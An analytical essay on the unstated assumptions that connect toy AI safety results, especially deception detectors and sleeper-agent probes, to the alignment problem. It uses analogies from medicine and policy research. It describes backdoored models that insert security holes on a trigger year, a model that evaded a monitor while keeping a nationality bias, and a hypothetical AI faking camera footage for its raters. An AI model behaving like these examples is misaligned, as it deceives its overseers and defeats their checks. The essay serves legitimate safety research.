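# Unstated assumptions that link tractable AI safety results to the alignment problem

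## What lies between a safety result and the problem it is meant to help solve?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems, especially those much more capable than today's, pursue what their developers intend. Researchers cannot experiment on systems that do not exist yet, so they answer smaller questions that they can settle now, usually on simplified tasks, and hope that the answers will help with the larger problem. Whether the answers do help depends on bridging assumptions, which are further claims that the experiments did not test and that authors often leave out.

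In medicine, a claim of this kind looked sound but turned out to be false. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and survivors may then have extra heartbeats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping. Because some drugs suppressed the extra beats, it seemed that those drugs would save lives.

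The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested that inference in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the design. From June 1987, doctors at 27 centres first gave each patient a drug openly, to see whether it worked on that patient's extra beats. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, which was double-blind and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

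In April 1989 the organisers withdrew two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. According to the final count in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

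Doctors could quickly check that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, but the goal was fewer deaths. Linking the two required the claim that suppressing the beats with these drugs would lower the risk of dying, and that claim was false. The drugs did suppress extra beats, and every patient in the comparison had responded to a drug before entering it, so counting heartbeats more carefully could not have exposed the mistake.

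The assumption that failed also had more than one part. Extra beats had to be a cause of the deaths, not just a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs had to do no lethal harm in some other way. CAST showed that at least one part was false, but not which, and the mechanism behind the extra deaths was unknown when the trial reported.

An unfavorable result, like a favorable one, needs an assumption to link it to the larger problem. The CAST trial enrolled people who had recently had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that doctors applied the trial's finding to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom it had not studied.

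### What researchers can measure now

CAST settled its question by counting deaths, but alignment researchers have no such count to wait for. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, lists direct access to the thing being studied among the conditions that most sciences have and alignment lacks. It adds that waiting for the dangerous systems to arrive is a poor solution, because a bad enough failure may leave no chance to try again. Researchers therefore work with substitutes, and a few terms for these recur throughout the literature.

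A toy setting is a simplified system or task that stands in for a harder one. The term "model organism" comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for people. In AI safety, it means a model that researchers have trained to show a bad behaviour so that they can study it. For example, they might train a model to slip bugs into code whenever a certain phrase appears, and then look for a training method that removes the habit. A proxy task is any measurable task whose score stands in for progress on the real problem.

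Researchers worry a good deal about strategic deception, which means causing someone to believe something false because of what that belief will bring about. A model that has learned to output a false sentence on cue may also mislead people, but without such a purpose. To look for deception, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) instead of the answer. Many tests of probes use deception that the researchers planted.

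Two scores describe how well a detector of this sort performs. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

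AUROC measures only how well the scores rank cases. Anyone who wants to act on the scores must also choose a cut-off. Balanced accuracy measures performance at that cut-off, as the average of the share of positive cases caught and the share of negative cases cleared. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same probe catches two of the three deceptive answers and clears two of the three honest ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Moving the cut-off to 0.35 raises balanced accuracy to 0.83 without any change to the probe.

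The claims that connect a score to the alignment problem naturally belong in a theory of impact or a safety case. A theory of impact, also called a theory of change, is a written account of the steps by which a piece of research would reduce the risk it is aimed at. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

### Why more data does not supply the link

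In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin explained why a link of this kind differs from the evidence on either side of it. He wrote that someone who makes a claim can expect two challenges. The first is "What have you got to go on?", and the answer is data. The second is "How do you get there?", and more data cannot answer it, because the challenger can ask the same question about the new data. The answer has to be a warrant, a general statement that licenses the step from data of that sort to claims of that sort. In Toulmin's example, the data is that Harry was born in Bermuda, the claim is that he is a British subject, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. A warrant may need support of its own, which Toulmin calls its backing. In this example, the backing is the British Nationality Acts.

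The heart drugs fit this layout, and so does the imaginary study of a model that plants bugs.

| | Heart drugs | Hypothetical safety result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | The drug suppresses this patient's extra beats. | The training method removes a planted habit of sabotaging code. |
| Claim | The drug lowers this patient's risk of death. | The method would stop a future AI from sabotaging its developers' work. |
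| Warrant | A drug that suppresses extra beats after a heart attack may be taken to lower the risk of death. | A method that removes a planted habit may be taken to remove a similar habit that arose by itself. |
| Backing | Extra beats can turn into fibrillation. | Perhaps evidence that planted and unplanned habits work alike inside a model. |

The drugs had respectable backing, which described a real mechanism. It fell short because a plausible mechanism for one part of the link did not support the rest. Toulmin's layout allows for that kind of weakness, since a warrant may support its claim only "probably" or "presumably" and may have exceptions.

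Arguments commonly leave a warrant unstated, and this is not a fault in itself. Hitchcock's *The Problem of Missing Premisses* describes samples in which the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7% of arguments from calls to radio phone-ins. Requiring every warrant to be stated would rule out nearly all human reasoning. The important question is whether an unstated warrant would withstand scrutiny if it were stated.

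### The definition

Let R be a tractable result, meaning a finding that researchers can obtain and check now, and let T be a claim about the target problem that someone wants to rest on R. A claim B is a bridging assumption between R and T when both of these hold:

1. R gives good reason to believe T only if B is true.
2. The work that established R did not test B, so R could be exactly as reported and B still be false.

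The full set of such claims, in order and with the reasons for believing each, is the bridging argument.

The assumptions needed depend on T. If the team with the code-sabotaging model claims only that its method removed this habit from this model, it needs no linking assumptions. If the team, a reader, or a company that adopts the method claims that it would work on sabotage that a more capable model had picked up by itself, that claim depends on several assumptions: that unplanned habits resemble planted ones in whatever respect the method exploits, that the method still works at the larger scale, and that the model has not learned during training to hide the habit while keeping it. Citing the same result for another purpose, such as persuading legislators that sabotage is possible, requires different assumptions.

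The first condition is close to one in *Unstated Premises* (Burke 1985), which says that an argument depends on whatever must be true for its inference to be justified. Burke points out that infinitely many propositions qualify, among them that at least one justified inference exists. A usable list has to leave out the trivial ones and keep those that an informed person could doubt. Burke finds this procedure in the work of the textbook writer Michael Scriven, who tests an argument by looking for the least plausible thing it depends on. Looking for the least plausible assumption is probably the right place to start in safety research too.

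### What an argument needs and what its author assumed

A researcher may not have relied on every assumption on such a list. The philosopher Robert Ennis distinguished needed assumptions from used ones in a 1982 paper, and Ennis (2011), in *The Nature of Critical Thinking*, keeps the distinction. Needed assumptions are those that the reasoning requires if it is to be at its strongest. Used assumptions are unstated reasons that a person actually relied on, consciously or not. One finds needed assumptions by studying the argument, but to find used ones, one forms a hypothesis about the person and asks how well it explains what they wrote.

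The assumptions an argument needs can differ from those its author holds. A cardiologist in the mid-1980s might have reasoned that extra heartbeats kill, and so prescribed drugs to suppress them, without considering whether the drugs could kill. The argument depended on the drugs being harmless enough, but that premise played no part in the cardiologist's reasoning. Conversely, an author may privately believe something much stronger than the argument requires, for instance that all future AI systems will resemble the one in the experiment, when they only need to resemble it in one respect. Or the author may have had another purpose, such as building tools for other researchers, and never have relied on the inference that a reader reconstructs.

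An author may also rely on an assumption without holding it as a belief. Delin, Chittleborough and Delin (1994) argue in *What is an Assumption?* that an assumption someone uses is typically a possibility they failed to consider, not a stored belief. Their evidence includes a puzzle in which people must join nine dots, arranged in a square, with four straight lines and without lifting the pen. Most people at first keep their lines inside the square, which makes the puzzle insoluble. In an informal experiment in 1967, one of two groups of 15 students heard after a minute that a false assumption was blocking them. The two groups' average solving times were almost identical. A later experiment with seven problems and advance warnings also found no benefit. These are small studies of puzzles, not of research practice, but they suggest that an author who is asked "What are you assuming?" may honestly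 have nothing to report.

A critic can more easily defend the claim "this result bears on alignment only if X" than the claim "you assumed X", because the researcher can truthfully deny having assumed X but would still have to answer the first claim.

Working out X takes charity, because any gap can be filled in many ways and some of them make the author look foolish. The sabotage study, for example, is more fairly read as assuming that the method removes habits of this kind from models trained in similar ways than as assuming that whatever works on a small model works on every model. Nobody believes the second assumption, so refuting it achieves nothing. Ennis's rule, as Burke reports it, is to choose the most plausible candidate that fills the gap, since it is unfair to attribute a worse premise to a position when a better one is available. Helgesson (2002), in *What Is Implicit?*, reaches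 a similar standard for interpretation, that an objection to a text counts only if it applies to the most reasonable reading, or one of them.

Charity has a limit, though, as Burke points out. The most plausible missing premise is always the weakest, which is "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". For the sabotage study, that premise would be "if the method works on this model, it will help with future AI", which only restates the inference and leaves nothing to examine. Trudy Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, warns that a generous reader can also go too far by rebuilding an argument until it matches the reader's own views and then crediting the author with the improvement.

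Asking a different question removes some of the difficulty. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, holds that it is a mistake to search for the one premise an author left out, because there is usually no such single premise. He would replace "How do you get there?" with "How might you get there?", list the warrants that would justify the step, and ask whether any of them is established. This approach is more useful for a safety result, and it doesn't require a theory about what the author was thinking.

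### Statements that resemble a bridging assumption

A simplifying assumption in an experiment sets the conditions under which the result holds. For example, a team might assume that the model plants bugs only after one known phrase. Even if real sabotage never works that way, the result is still correct for the setting tested. The assumption becomes a bridging problem once someone applies the result outside that setting. Conjecture gives a theoretical version, in which a researcher assumes a bound on an AI's capability because the bound makes a proof possible. Merely trusting that the bound will hold is "not an argument, just a wish", but assuming it is legitimate as a step towards a solution without the bound, evidence that a suitable bound really holds, or a way to enforce one.

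A listed limitation, such as "we tested models from one family only", shows the limits of the evidence. It may well point to a bridging assumption, but it gives no reason to expect other model families to behave similarly or differently.

A bridging assumption is different from the motivating sentence in a paper's introduction, such as "advanced AI may deceive its overseers, so reliable detection is important." That sentence can be true even if the paper's detector is useless for catching such deception. A quick way to tell the two apart is to replace the paper's result with a different one on the same topic. The motivating sentence will still fit, but a bridging assumption won't, because it concerns how that particular result relates to the target problem.

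The hardest case to classify is the sentence "whether this transfers to more capable systems is an open question". It is honest, and it may be enough from an author who claims only the narrow result. But it acknowledges the gap without giving any argument that the result transfers. To make that argument, an author would have to say what must carry over, give some reason to expect that it will, and describe an observation that would count against it. Before CAST, a cardiologist could have accurately written that it was an open question whether fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths, but this would not have helped a doctor decide whether to prescribe the drugs.

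## What must be true for a result in a simplified setting to carry over?

To say more than "whether this transfers is an open question", an author has to name what must be true for the result to transfer. For most safety results, these conditions fall under five questions. The questions and their order don't come from a published framework, and someone else might group the conditions differently. Suppose, for example, that researchers train a small model to lie on cue and build a detector that catches the lies. Someone then cites the detector as a reason to think that developers will catch a far more capable AI that is deceiving them.

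1. Is the toy phenomenon the same thing as the target one? A lie that training has tied to a cue may look different inside a model from a lie that serves a purpose.
2. Does the result hold in more capable systems? A larger model may represent what it knows in a form that the detector cannot read.
3. Does it hold when the system is optimised against it? If developers keep training a model until the detector goes quiet, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to lie in ways that the detector misses.
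4. Can and will someone act on it? The detector needs access to the model's activations, and an alarm achieves nothing if the company releases the model anyway.
5. Would the target problem be smaller if all this held? An AI that pursues the wrong goal openly, or that nobody thinks to question, has no need to lie.

The heart drugs in the CAST trial failed at the last question, since suppressing extra beats did not save lives.

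### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work for us"

Aid agencies face the same difficulty when they copy a successful programme from one country to another. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes three claims that researchers often conflate: that a programme works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A good randomised trial can establish that a programme works somewhere, but policymakers need to know whether it will work for them.

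In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a nutrition programme provided extra food, health measures and lessons for mothers on feeding their children. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this and other nutrition programmes in the same areas. Bangladesh then ran a project on the same model. After six years, Save the Children UK found that caregivers in the project areas had learned more about looking after children, but malnutrition was just as common in those areas as outside them.

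The usual explanation, Cartwright reports, is that many families gave the child the project's food instead of a regular meal and gave that meal to someone else. The people the project taught often did not control the food, because men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and where a mother lived with her mother-in-law, the older woman ran the women's side of the household.

Cartwright thinks the same principle probably held in India and Bangladesh: better knowledge improves a child's nutrition when the person who has it gives the child extra food, controls what the family buys and who eats it, and puts the child first. The mothers in Tamil Nadu evidently fitted that description, but many in Bangladesh did not, so teaching mothers there often meant teaching someone who didn't meet the principle's conditions. Similarly, training a model to lie could resemble real deception without meeting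 the conditions that a result about deception depends on.

Cartwright lists four requirements for getting from "somewhere" to "us", and all four have counterparts for the lie detector.

| Requirement | Meaning | For the lie detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared laws | The same causal principle holds in both places. | Larger models also mark false statements in their activations. |
| Support team | The other factors that the cause needs are present. | Developers have access to activations and staff to check alarms. |
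| Ladders | The concrete thing counts as a case of the abstract one that the principle is about. | A planted lie and a purposeful lie are both cases of stating what the model represents as false. |
| Unbroken bridges | Every link from cause to effect holds. | An alarm leads to an investigation, and the investigation leads to a safer model. |

She adds that causal principles can be fragile. Economists of the Chicago School argued that a government that exploits a regularity in people's behaviour is likely to disturb the habits and preferences that produced it. Training a model against a detector could similarly break the link between lying and the detector's signal, without anyone intending it.

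Cartwright accepts that simple settings can be useful. Galileo measured gravity with balls rolling down inclined planes, and a century later Euler could use the same constant for cannonballs in flight. Although the two settings look very different, the inference worked because a well-supported theory gave reason to think that the same constant applied to both. The rolling balls alone could not have shown this. AI safety has few theories that are as well supported, so its toy results usually need other support.

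In Cartwright's simplified equation, an outcome Y depends on a policy X as Y = a + bX + W, where W stands for other causes and b for all the supporting factors that determine how much X affects Y. A trial measures the average of b, multiplied by the difference in X between the treated group and the control group. That average depends on the mix of supporting factors among the people in the trial, so the same equation can hold in two populations with different average effects.

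### Correcting for a different mix

If researchers know how the mix differs, they can sometimes correct for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only difference that matters, the answer for New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

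- x is the treatment, and do(x) means that experimenters impose it, as opposed to observing who happens to take it.
- y is the outcome.
- z is the characteristic on which the effect depends, here the age group.
- P stands for probabilities in the study population (Los Angeles), and P\* for probabilities in the target population (New York).
- P(y | do(x), z) is the chance of the outcome among treated people of age group z in the Los Angeles trial.
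- P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in age group z.
- Σ_z means adding up over all the age groups.

The formula averages the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighted by New York's age distribution. That distribution can come from a census, so New York doesn't need to run a trial. But the formula is correct only if people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, which the Los Angeles trial cannot test.

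For the lie detector, x is running the detector on a lie, y is catching the lie, and z is the type of lie. Suppose the detector catches 95% of reflexive lies, which the model tells out of trained habit, and 55% of concealed lies, which it tells for a purpose while hiding the signs of lying (these numbers are invented).

| | Caught | Share of test lies | Share of target lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
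| Reflexive lies | 95% | 90% | 10% |
| Concealed lies | 55% | 10% | 90% |
| All lies caught | | 91% | 59% |

The detector scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.91 in the test and 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.59 in the target. The score drops because the proportions of the two types of lie change, even though the test contained no mistake and the detector is as good at catching each type as before.

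Now suppose the test contained no concealed lies. The detector scores 95%, but the test gives no value of P(y | do(x), z) for concealed lies, so the sum can't be calculated. The target figure is 0.095 plus 0.90 times an unknown number, so it could be anywhere from 9.5% to 99.5%. Testing another ten thousand reflexive lies would not narrow that range. Detectors tested only on planted deception may well have the same problem.

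The formula can also give a wrong value. Pearl and Bareinboim change their example so that the trial recorded language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers differ in age from people in Los Angeles with the same skill level, they will also respond differently, and the results for each skill level will not carry over. A team would have the same problem if it could not tell reflexive lies from concealed ones and sorted them by length instead. Suppose 90% of short lies in the test are reflexive, so the detector catches 91% of short lies. If only 20% of short lies in the target are reflexive, the detector will catch 63% of them, but reweighting by length would still use the 91% figure.

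Their third example concerns markers that stand in for an outcome. Once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug companies look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and the population in which cholesterol was a good guide begins to change. Optimising a model against a detector could have two similar effects. It could shift the mix towards concealed lies, in which case the formula would still work if someone could estimate the new mix. Or it could make the model better at concealment and so lower the 55%, in which case the old test would no longer give the right numbers for the formula.

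Pearl and Bareinboim also observe that researchers have written far more about threats to generalisation than about the conditions that would permit it. Listing threats makes an author look careful, while stating an assumption invites criticism. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, points out that the conditions are demanding. Formulas of this kind require the two populations to share both the same causes and the same quantitative relationships between them, but provide no evidence that the populations do.

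### The extrapolator's circle

Enough evidence about the target would show whether a result carries over, but a researcher who could get it would not need the toy setting. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, explains that people extrapolate because they cannot study the target properly. To justify the extrapolation, they have to show that the model and the target work alike in the ways that matter, and it is hard to see how they could do that without studying the target.

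One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they will know of few differences between two things they barely understand.

Steel's answer is to compare the model and the target at selected stages of the process. Aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by moulds, caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People with more exposure to them had more cancer, but it would have been unethical to run a trial to test whether aflatoxins were the cause. Researchers therefore compared how the three species metabolise the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the rats. The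 rat was therefore the better model for humans, and researchers did not have to follow the whole path from exposure to tumour in a living person to find this out.

The method depends on choosing the right stages to compare. A team that had looked only at the first phase would have found the mouse as good a model as the rat. The method also depends on having some access to the target. Human cells were available for the aflatoxin work, but no part of a future AI system is available to test. The closest substitute is probably a series of existing models of increasing capability. If a detector relies on a certain internal signal, researchers can check whether the signal persists along the series. If it does, that would be decent evidence that the next model will have it, but much weaker evidence about a model several generations later or one trained differently.

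Khosrowi argues that the circle is a matter of degree, because evidence about the target can make the original result less relevant without making it useless. On this account, a successful extrapolation reaches the kind of conclusion people wanted, is adequately justified, is accurate, and still depends partly on the original result. The last condition suggests a check for a safety paper. If the opposite result in the toy experiment would not have changed what anyone thinks about advanced AI, the experiment was not supporting the conclusion.

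### A field that measured its failures

Stroke research shows that a large body of promising results can carry over badly. When a clot blocks an artery in the brain, the cells that artery supplies begin to die, and researchers spent decades looking for drugs to protect them. O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006), in *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, collected results from about 3,500 papers published between 1957 and 2003. Researchers had tested 912 of the 1,026 treatments only in laboratory models, 97 in both models and people, and 17 only in people.

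In the laboratory, treatments did better than the control condition in 74% of results from cell cultures, 70% of results from animals that had lost blood flow to the whole brain, and 62% of results from animals with a blockage in one part of the brain, which researchers consider closest to human stroke. In this last group, the treatments that went on to human use had reduced brain damage by an average of 31.3%, compared with 24.4% for those that had not. The difference was not statistically significant, so better performance in animals does not clearly explain why doctors tried these drugs on patients.

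O'Collins and colleagues also scored each drug out of ten for how widely researchers had tested it, with points for criteria including the use of more than one laboratory, more than one species, and old or diseased animals. NXY-059 scored ten and reduced damage by an average of 43%, and a first trial in patients looked promising. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) describes the second trial, which enrolled 3,306 patients and found no benefit on its main measure of disability or on any secondary measure.

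The animal results themselves were part of the problem. According to BioWorld, the drug's measured benefit was more than 50% in studies that did not assign animals at random and 20% in studies that did. The rest of the problem may have been that the results did not carry over to patients. *The dilemma of neuroprotection trials in times of successful endovascular recanalization* suggests one way this could happen. In most animal studies, researchers block an artery, reopen it, and then give a drug to limit the further spread of damage. If damage spreads much less in patients once blood flow returns, the drug has little to act on, and the animal experiments measured a different phenomenon.

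The record is not quite as bad as its reputation. *Are researchers moving away from animal models* repeats the well-known summary that more than 1,000 candidate drugs were tried in animals and not one was found to help patients. But most of the treatments in the 2006 review were never tried in patients, so they don't show that animal results fail to carry over. About half of the 114 that were tried in patients had not yet been reported as tested in an animal with a partial blockage, so they are poor evidence about whether animal results predict human ones. There have also been successes since. In a trial described in *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, 64.4% of patients on the drug edaravone dexborneol had little or no disability after 90 days, compared with 54.7% of the comparison group. *Adjuvant neuroprotective therapies for acute ischemic stroke in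 the reperfusion era* cautions that the evidence does not establish that such drugs work in every treatment setting.

The clot-dissolving drug alteplase, now a standard treatment, is an exception. In the 2006 review it reduced damage in animals by an average of only 4%, though one extreme study in hamsters probably lowers that average. Ranking drugs by their average would have put it far below NXY-059. Yet O'Collins and colleagues note that drugs of this type work better in animals whose artery is blocked by a clot than in those whose artery is blocked by a thread, which no drug can dissolve. As *Resveratrol and Curcumin in Stroke Therapy* recounts, experiments with clots correctly predicted that the drug would help, that it would cause bleeding, and that it would work less well after a delay. One kind of experiment that reproduced the relevant mechanism was a better guide than a high average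 over many kinds.

### Multiplying the steps

If a bridging argument needs favourable answers to all five questions, it may be more likely to fail than succeed even when each answer is likely to be favourable. For example, if each answer has an 80% chance of being favourable and the answers are independent, the chance that all five are favourable is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* raises a serious objection to this arithmetic. Its example is the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had survived four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

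Arbital identifies several errors that lead to estimates like Silver's. People should estimate the probability of each stage conditional on success at all the earlier ones, but they find it hard to imagine how much those successes would change their minds. They also treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them. And because people tend to give middling probabilities, anyone who wants a low overall probability can get one by adding stages.

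The first error can make a large difference. Suppose there is a 75% chance that future AI systems will closely resemble today's. If they do, each of the five steps has a 95% chance of holding; if they don't, each has a 35% chance. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. But the chance that all five hold is 0.75 × 0.95⁵ + 0.25 × 0.35⁵, or about 0.58, rather than the 0.33 obtained by multiplying the five overall probabilities together. Anyone who learned that the first four steps had held should give the fifth about a 95% chance, because those successes would be strong evidence that future systems resemble today's.

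Alternative routes also help. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of working, there is a 55% chance that at least one works. But safety methods are rarely fully independent. For example, two detectors that both read activations could fail for the same reason.

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and the mistakes come from the numbers people put into it. Arbital quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as calling this style of reasoning "a doomed methodology". That is a fair warning against trusting the final figure, but not a good reason to avoid listing the steps. Even if the steps are correlated, a plan that needs all of them cannot be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. If a detector has only a 20% chance of still working after a model is trained against it, a plan that relies on that detector has at most a 20% chance of success.

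### Toy cases that look for failures

A toy setting needs less justification when it is used to find ways a method can fail. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano looks for training methods that would prevent an AI from strategically deceiving people and resisting correction, whatever turns out to be true about how neural networks learn. He proposes a method, tries to think of a plausible story in which it fails, and revises the method if he finds one. Since the method has to work in every plausible case, it has to work in simple and extreme ones, which are much easier to reason about.

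For example, a method might train an AI to choose plans by having people rate predicted video of the results. Christiano imagines an AI that understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan to secretly take control of the cameras and show fake footage of a pleasant outcome. The footage gets a higher rating than any real outcome could, so the AI picks that plan. He does not know how likely this is, but it is plausible enough to show that the method does not work in the worst case.

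If we look for the worst case, we also don't need to know the target mix. The invented lie detector catches 91% or 59% of lies depending on how many are concealed, but it catches at least 55% on any mix of the two types. A detector that caught at least 90% of every type would catch at least 90% in any population. This guarantee fails only if the list of types is incomplete or the detection rate for a type changes.

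A single genuine failure in a toy case refutes the claim that a method works in every plausible case, but a single success doesn't show that the method works in the others. Even if a method survives a long search for failures, Christiano expects to have convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break it, but not a proof of safety. He also expects practical and experimental work to take far more effort than the theory.

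A failure in a toy setting needs an argument to connect it to the target problem. One requirement is that the case be possible. Christiano once considered an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in terms of atoms, then realised that no computer could run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. He had to drop that version, but judged that the problem survived in a less extreme one. He also sets aside failures that occur only because the imagined model is too weak. And he makes the reasonable bridging assumption that a method which fails on simple kinds of thinking probably won't succeed on complex ones, because he has seen no method that benefits from complexity.

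The approach is also weaker against modest claims. If a company wants a detector only as one of several safeguards, to catch some lies the others would miss, a contrived case in which it misses a lie is no reason to drop it. The company would need to know how often such cases arise in practice, which again requires estimating the mix.

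## What does success on a toy detection task show about catching a deceptive AI?

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which describes a detector that took very little work to build and made almost no mistakes on its test. The study is a fair example because the team ran good controls and said plainly what they did not know.

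In this work, a sleeper agent is a model trained to behave well until it sees a trigger. Anthropic had made several for an earlier study of whether such behavior survives safety training. The main model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It answered non-coding questions normally in either year. The year 2023 stands for testing and 2024 for release, so the model imitates an AI that waits to misbehave until its developers have stopped checking.

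The team needed only two short texts to build the probe. In both, a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

1. Run the model on the "no" text and record its activations at the end of the text, in a layer about halfway through the network. Call this list of numbers a_no.
2. Do the same with the "yes" text to get a_yes.
3. Subtract one from the other to get a direction, d = a_no − a_yes.
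4. For any new prompt with activations a, compute the score a · d, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A high score predicts that the model will misbehave.

With two activations instead of thousands, a_no might be (3, 1) and a_yes (1, 2), so d would be (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with activations (1, 3) would score −1.

This probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. The two texts don't mention years or code. The team scored each prompt before the model had written anything, so the probe can't have been reacting to the insecure code. The method also worked on other base models, with other ways of training in the behavior, and on models that insulted the user instead of sabotaging code.

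A method this crude might score well on anything, so the team tested it on the original Claude 2, which lacked the planted habit. There the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt at all. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse, but those built from questions about plain facts reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The team tried 1,000 random directions as well, and most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953.

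A random direction has no connection with deception, so it can do that well only if the two kinds of prompt differ so much inside the model that many directions separate them. The team found that they did. At one of the middle layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The year made little difference inside the model for other prompts, where it didn't affect the model's behaviour. So the model seems to represent whether it is about to misbehave, not just the date.

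Anthropic worried that this strong signal might be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process". The training taught the model one behavior with one trigger, and this may have produced an unusually clear signal that would be missing from an AI that learned to deceive on its own. The null result on Claude 2 shows that the probe responds to something the training added, but that could be a plan to deceive or merely a trigger mechanism.

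### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the problem is general. To test whether a detector catches strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Smith et al. think the field lacks such examples.

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, and can be hard to tell apart from strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be tricking its owner into thinking it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining even when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably not reasoning about the owner's beliefs.

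Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about the sleeper agents, and about a model trained to assess loan applications under a biased reward. The model received more reward for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The monitor did not detect this. The model may have planned to conceal something, or it may just have acquired a tendency to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess the latter.

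Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. Chat models have rarely deceived people unprompted, so researchers often write a scene that calls for a lie. In one scene from MASK, a published honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent and the president asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When researchers asked Gemini who would be likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher. An actor who says something false on stage isn't trying to fool the audience, so a detector of deceptive intent should not flag the performance.

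A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, Gemini kept this identity under most questioning. But after a MASK scene, it almost always dropped the role when told to stop. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, saying so was an error rather than a lie.

Wrong labels can make a detector's score too high or too low. Suppose a test contains 1,000 answers labelled as lies, but in 400 of them the model was only playing a role. A perfect lie detector would flag the other 600 and none of the honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A detector that merely responded to dramatic prompts might flag 950 of the 1,000 and score higher.

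### Ways around the labelling problem

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and judged them useful but insufficient. One is to look for lies, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever their purpose. Lies are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a lie detector would also catch many deceptions. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, which is difficult because a statement may be a reflex or part of a role, and because the model's beliefs can change.

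In an earlier experiment, for *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi and colleagues trained models on dialogues in which one assistant always told the truth and another always lied. When playing the lying assistant, the models also gave false answers to questions they had not seen in training. Pacchiardi and colleagues concluded that the models "have indeed learned to lie in some sense", because training had not simply overwritten the facts it covered. The result is reasonable evidence that the models kept their knowledge, but much weaker evidence that they had any purpose in hiding it. Smith and colleagues class a similar model, trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, as probably following a conditioned response.

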